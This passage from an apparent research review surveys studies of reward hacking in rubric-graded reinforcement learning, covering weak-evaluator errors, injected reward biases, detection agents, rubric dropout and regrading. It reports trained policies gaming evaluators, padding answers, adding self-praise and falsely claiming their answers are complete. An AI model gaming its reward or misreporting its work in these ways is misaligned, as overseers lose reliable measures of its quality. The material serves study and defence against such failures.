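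The first four rows describe answers from the policy before training. The rise in the exploitation rate is better evidence of hacking than its level, because ordinary mistakes alone can make the rate fairly high. If an answer meets 25 of 100 criteria and the evaluator credits those 25 and mistakenly credits ten others, 29% of its credits are wrong even before training. With GPT-4o-mini, the rate also rose by about 25 percentage points in medicine when the researchers trained larger policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters.

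Training with the weaker evaluator brought some improvement by the panel's standard. In medicine, the panel's score for the policy rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then levelled off and slipped to 0.36 while the training evaluator's score kept rising. HealthBench scores showed a similar pattern.

| Training step | Trained with GPT-4o-mini | Trained with gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.214 | 0.214 |
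| 100 | 0.255 | 0.266 |
| 200 | 0.293 | 0.303 |
| 300 | 0.282 | 0.317 |
| 350 | 0.285 | 0.319 |
| 450 | 0.277 | 0.316 |

The policy trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and had lost about a fifth of its gain by step 450. (The paper reports a quarter, but its figures give 19%.) It still scored well above the untrained model. The stronger evaluator helped mostly by allowing the policy to improve for longer.

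#### Three kinds of error

The researchers collected 53,447 cases in which the training evaluator gave credit and the whole panel refused it. GPT-5.4 described what had gone wrong in each case, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions into groups. The criterion about engineers across Europe copying the bridge can illustrate all three:

- In 36.0% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them. For example, it might say that engineers copied the bridge without saying where.
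- In 34.6%, the evaluator credited something that the answer only implied, perhaps by calling the bridge influential.
- In 29.4%, the evaluator accepted a related but different statement, such as that engineers from across Europe visited the bridge.

GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as gpt-oss-120b, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both and hardly changed during training. The grading prompt already included an instruction to reject an answer that met only part of a criterion, so splitting such criteria into single requirements might work better than a firmer instruction. The classification depends on the panel being right, because one of its members wrote the descriptions.

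#### A check without another evaluator

Running three large models on every criterion at every checkpoint is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a measure called the self-internalisation gap, which needs only the policy's own probabilities. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt and have it write ten answers. They then calculate how probable the policy finds those answers with the rubric in the prompt and without it:

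gap = average of [log π(answer without the rubric) − log π(answer with the rubric)],

where each logarithm is an average per token. If the two averages are −1.2 and −0.9, the gap is −0.3. The gap is normally negative and moves towards zero as the policy learns to write, without seeing the rubric, the kind of answer it would write if it could see it.

Within each run, the gap correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97 and peaked within 100 steps of that score's peak. The training evaluator's score peaked at or near the end of every run, so a developer could not use it to decide when to stop. Using the gap to choose a checkpoint had a fairly small practical benefit. In medical training with GPT-4o-mini at three policy sizes, choosing the checkpoint with the highest training score lost 0.45–1.81% of the panel's reward, while choosing the one with the best gap lost at most 0.13%.

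The panel also scored answers that the model wrote with the rubric in its prompt. Even before training, these answers scored 0.75 in medicine, about twice the highest score that the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini reached without the rubric. The model could already meet most criteria when it knew what they were. Much of the remaining difficulty on a new question may be guessing what its rubric contains, which has little to do with medical knowledge.

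The gap treats answers written to satisfy the rubric as the target. It therefore cannot reveal a rubric that rewards the wrong things.

### Meeting the rubric with a worse answer

Mahmoud and colleagues' second finding concerns this kind of failure. They compared the policy trained in the medical run using the stronger evaluator, gpt-oss-120b, to the original model on 500 prompts. The same three panel models judged the answers from both, with and without the rubric. They preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they didn't.

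In the second comparison, the panel rated each answer from 1 to 7 on five qualities and gave an overall score.

| Quality | Original model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Training with a better evaluator made the decline in ratings smaller but did not prevent it. With GPT-4o-mini as the training evaluator, the overall rating given by GPT-5.4 fell by 2.26 points in medicine and 1.65 in science. With gpt-oss-120b, it fell by 0.95 and 0.31. Even in science with gpt-oss-120b, where the drop was smallest, the trained policy won only 37.6% of comparisons with the original model.

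The researchers traced the problem to what the rubrics reward. They sorted 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the total weight went to things an answer should contain, such as a particular fact or a safety warning. Only 8.6% went to avoiding errors or unwanted content. Training raised the share of content criteria that the policy met from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of avoidance criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

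Among answers to the same prompt, those that met more of the criteria for required content tended to be longer (correlation 0.53) and to contain more incorrect claims (0.20). The share of claims that were incorrect had almost no correlation with the number of these criteria met (−0.01). This suggests that errors accumulated mainly because the policy made more claims. The analysis is correlational, and the researchers did not test whether training a policy on rubrics with more weight on errors would eliminate the problem.

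The comparison without the rubric is not entirely neutral, because its prompt told the evaluators to pay special attention to factual correctness and to score a long answer with several errors below a shorter accurate one. This standard is reasonable for medical advice, but it favours the original model's style, and no human ratings show which answers patients or doctors would prefer.

The effect was also much weaker on HealthBench prompts, where the overall rating without a rubric fell by only 0.24 points. The difference probably comes from the prompts, on which the policy's answers grew by a factor of 1.7 instead of nearly three. Mahmoud and colleagues link the weaker pattern to HealthBench's more balanced criteria, which give 22.5% of the weight to avoiding errors and unwanted content. The criteria cannot explain the smaller fall in these ratings, because the evaluators did not see them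 and the policy was the same.

### Adding a known bias

These experiments infer reward hacking from disagreements between evaluators. Wang, Hao and colleagues, whose decomposition of a score into quality, bias and noise appears above, made the bias visible by adding it themselves. Their reward was

reward = rubric score + 0.5 × b,

where b is 1 if the answer has a chosen feature and 0 if it doesn't. The features were certain words, phrases of blessing, self-praise and a fixed format. Qwen3.5-27B supplied both parts of the reward, and the researchers trained Qwen3-4B with each feature on HealthBench and on VerInstruct, a set of general instructions.

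The policy hacked the reward in six of the eight runs. The researchers dated the start of the hacking to the first step at which two measures had both passed their thresholds: the gap between the full reward and the rubric score, and the share of high-scoring answers with the feature. They repeated this with 12 pairs of thresholds and used the most common result.

| Dataset | Feature | Odds ratio early in training | Onset (training step) |
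|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | Certain words | 1.09 | 116 |
| VerInstruct | Fixed format | 0.86 | 301 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| HealthBench | Phrases of blessing | 1.02 | 68 |
| HealthBench | Certain words | 0.91 | 91 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |

The odds ratio compares how often a feature occurs in good answers and in other answers during the first 60 steps. A value of 1 means that the feature is equally common in both, and a value below 1 means that it is less common in good answers. On both datasets, the policy exploited features with higher odds ratios earlier, probably because training for quality spreads them at first, or at least does not suppress them. The pattern is tentative because there were only six runs. If it holds, agreement studies may miss the biases that a policy exploits first, since a bias towards something that good answers often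 contain does little to lower an evaluator's agreement with people.

The hacked policies were also less capable than those trained without the added bias. On HealthBench, training without the bias raised the score from 42.8 to 47.4. The policy reached 44.4 with the bonus for certain words and 43.2 with the bonus for blessings, but fell to 36.1 with the bonus for self-praise. On a test of instruction following, training without the bias raised the score from 31.7 to 33.3, while all three hacked policies finished between 23.7 and 27.3. Arena-Hard scores often did not reflect these losses, so a general benchmark that relies on a model's preferences is a weak safeguard. For example, the self-praising policy from VerInstruct scored 10.5 on Arena-Hard, compared with 8.5 for the policy trained without the bias.

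#### Finding the onset from training logs

Real training has no separate bias term to monitor, so Wang, Hao and colleagues built an agent that looks for hacking in the training logs. It receives the prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores, but not the rubric score without the bonus. It compares early and late answers to identify a possible shortcut, then narrows down when that shortcut became common.

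The best version's estimates were off by a total of 120 steps over the six runs, and 82 of those came from the run with the fixed format. General coding agents based on Claude Code were off by 198 to 420 steps in total. Simpler monitors that examined one step at a time missed the hacking in three runs. All six runs contained hacking with a single known bias, so these results do not measure the agent's false alarm rate or how well it would separate several biases at once.

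### Dropping criteria at random

Yang and colleagues tried to make reward hacking harder to learn. They first trained Qwen3-8B in the usual way and tested it every 20 steps on separate benchmarks. On the hard part of HealthBench, the score Claude gave the model peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then fell, while the score GPT-4o-mini gave it rose to 72%. The gap between the two scores grew from 29 to 44 percentage points. On ResearchQA, a set of questions about scientific research, Claude's score for the model fell more than 21 points from its peak.

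Their remedy, rubric dropout, leaves out a random part of the rubric at each training step. It omits the same criteria for every answer to a prompt, so GRPO can still compare the answers fairly. Testing always uses the full rubric. The method needs no extra calls to the evaluator.

When criteria are randomly left out, a trick that satisfies one important criterion gets a less reliable reward than an improvement that satisfies several. Suppose one answer leads its group by three points because of a single criterion worth three, and another leads by three points because of three criteria worth one each. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being left out, both leads average 1.5 points. The first lead is always 3 or 0, so its standard deviation is 1.5, compared with 0.87 for the second. Yang and colleagues present this reasoning as motivation and do not claim to have established the mechanism.

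The table shows Claude's scores for the 8B policies, in percent. The late average covers steps 400 to 600.

| Criteria left out | HealthBench-Hard, peak | HealthBench-Hard, late average | ResearchQA, peak | ResearchQA, late average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it. A developer who saved the ordinary policy at its peak on ResearchQA would have a score of 67.5, ten points above the best late average with dropout. Stopping at the peak therefore helped more than dropout, but finding the peak requires a reference evaluator. Dropout is more useful to a developer who cannot run that evaluator regularly.

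The medical gains may also be within the normal variation between runs. The researchers trained most configurations only once, but they trained two 4B medical policies with 50% dropout. These had late averages of 26.2 and 23.1, compared with 23.2 for the ordinary policy. The reported 3.0-point gain comes from the better run, and the other run shows no gain. The seven-point gain on ResearchQA is more convincing because it exceeds the 3.1-point difference between the two dropout runs, but it comes from single runs.

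Leaving out 60% of the criteria lowered the medical score slightly, perhaps because too little of the rubric remained. A method that gave more weight to criteria on which the answers differed also did worse than ordinary training. It may have concentrated the reward on the criteria the policy was learning to exploit.

Rubrics often contain several versions of the same requirement, which weakens dropout. If three criteria all reward a clear structure and each has a 50% chance of being left out, all three are left out together only one time in eight. Yang and colleagues therefore tested a version that groups criteria with similar wording and drops each group together. Grouping raised the late scores by another 0.8 to 2.8 points. The 2.8-point gain comes from the 4B medical policies and shrinks to about 0.9 when both runs of each kind are averaged.

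### Regrading unsupported claims

A stricter prompt can expose some failures without a stronger model. *OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways to prepare a policy for training on rubric scores. In one, the policy first imitated complete answers from a larger model that had seen the rubric and been told to maximize the score. In the other, called on-policy distillation, the policy wrote its own answers and learned to match the larger model's probabilities for each next token. Both policies then trained with GRPO, using Qwen3-32B as the evaluator.

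On science questions, the policy that had started with imitation increasingly claimed that its answers were correct or complete without providing the required content. A search for phrases typical of such claims flagged 75.2% of its answers after 600 steps, compared with 1.7% of the other policy's. The researchers then had Qwen3-32B regrade the flagged answers and told it to give no credit for such claims alone and to quote the text that satisfied each criterion.

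| Preparation before GRPO | Original score | Score after regrading |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating complete answers | 0.830 | 0.404 |
| On-policy distillation | 0.894 | 0.889 |

Most of the fall came from the new verdicts, since an automatic check of the quotations lowered the score only from 0.422 to 0.404. Qwen3-32B could therefore detect much of the problem with suitable instructions, and the original prompt was part of the cause. This experiment did not use the stricter prompt as a training reward, so it doesn't show whether the policy would have found another shortcut.

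The hacking also left GRPO with less to learn from, because all eight answers tied with full credit in 41.2% of the groups from the first policy. Changing the larger model's instructions did not stop the hacking. In another run, the larger model was told to write a complete answer, with no mention of maximizing the score. The resulting policy learned to list what an answer should contain instead of writing it, and regrading lowered its score from 0.677 to 0.362.

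The near-constant score in the second row needs some caution because the researchers regraded only the flagged answers. A stricter evaluator might also have removed credit from some of the other 98%. For their final comparison, they had GPT-4o-mini apply a similar rule to every answer on a held-out test set. On-policy distillation still scored higher, but by much less, with 0.735 against 0.682 for the 3B policy and 0.829 against 0.815 for the 7B policy. The two tests used different answers and evaluators, and possibly different checkpoints.

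### Comparing the panel with experts

The main limit of these experiments is that they usually compare the training evaluator with another language model, not with people. Even the "clean" rubric score of Wang, Hao and colleagues comes from Qwen3.5-27B. Mahmoud and colleagues tested how well their evaluators matched medical and science experts, using about 3,200 expert verdicts on single criteria in each field. The table gives macro F1 in percent.

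| Evaluator | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 76.3 | 74.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 80.2 | 80.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 79.7 | 79.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80.6 | 80.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.9 | 81.3 |
| Unanimous panel | 80.5 | 80.3 |

The panel matched the experts about as well as human graders match one another on similar benchmarks. But it was hardly better than gpt-oss-120b, one of the training evaluators it was meant to check. GPT-4o-mini's agreement with the experts was only 4 to 6 points lower than gpt-oss-120b's, while its agreement with the panel had been 9 to 16 points lower. This comparison is rough because the measures and the answers differ, but part of the close agreement between gpt-oss-120b and the panel may reflect tendencies that large models share. The researchers describe their exploitation rates as a lower bound because all three panel members have to reject a criterion,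 but experts would sometimes accept a criterion that all three reject.

The experts also graded answers by GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo rather than the trained policies, so their verdicts have the same limitation as the human comparisons from 2023. Yang and colleagues point out that a constant bias in the reference evaluator could not make its score fall while the training score rises. But a bias against a particular style could, if the policy adopted that style during training. To rule this out, people would have to rate answers from several stages of the same run without knowing which stage each answer came from.
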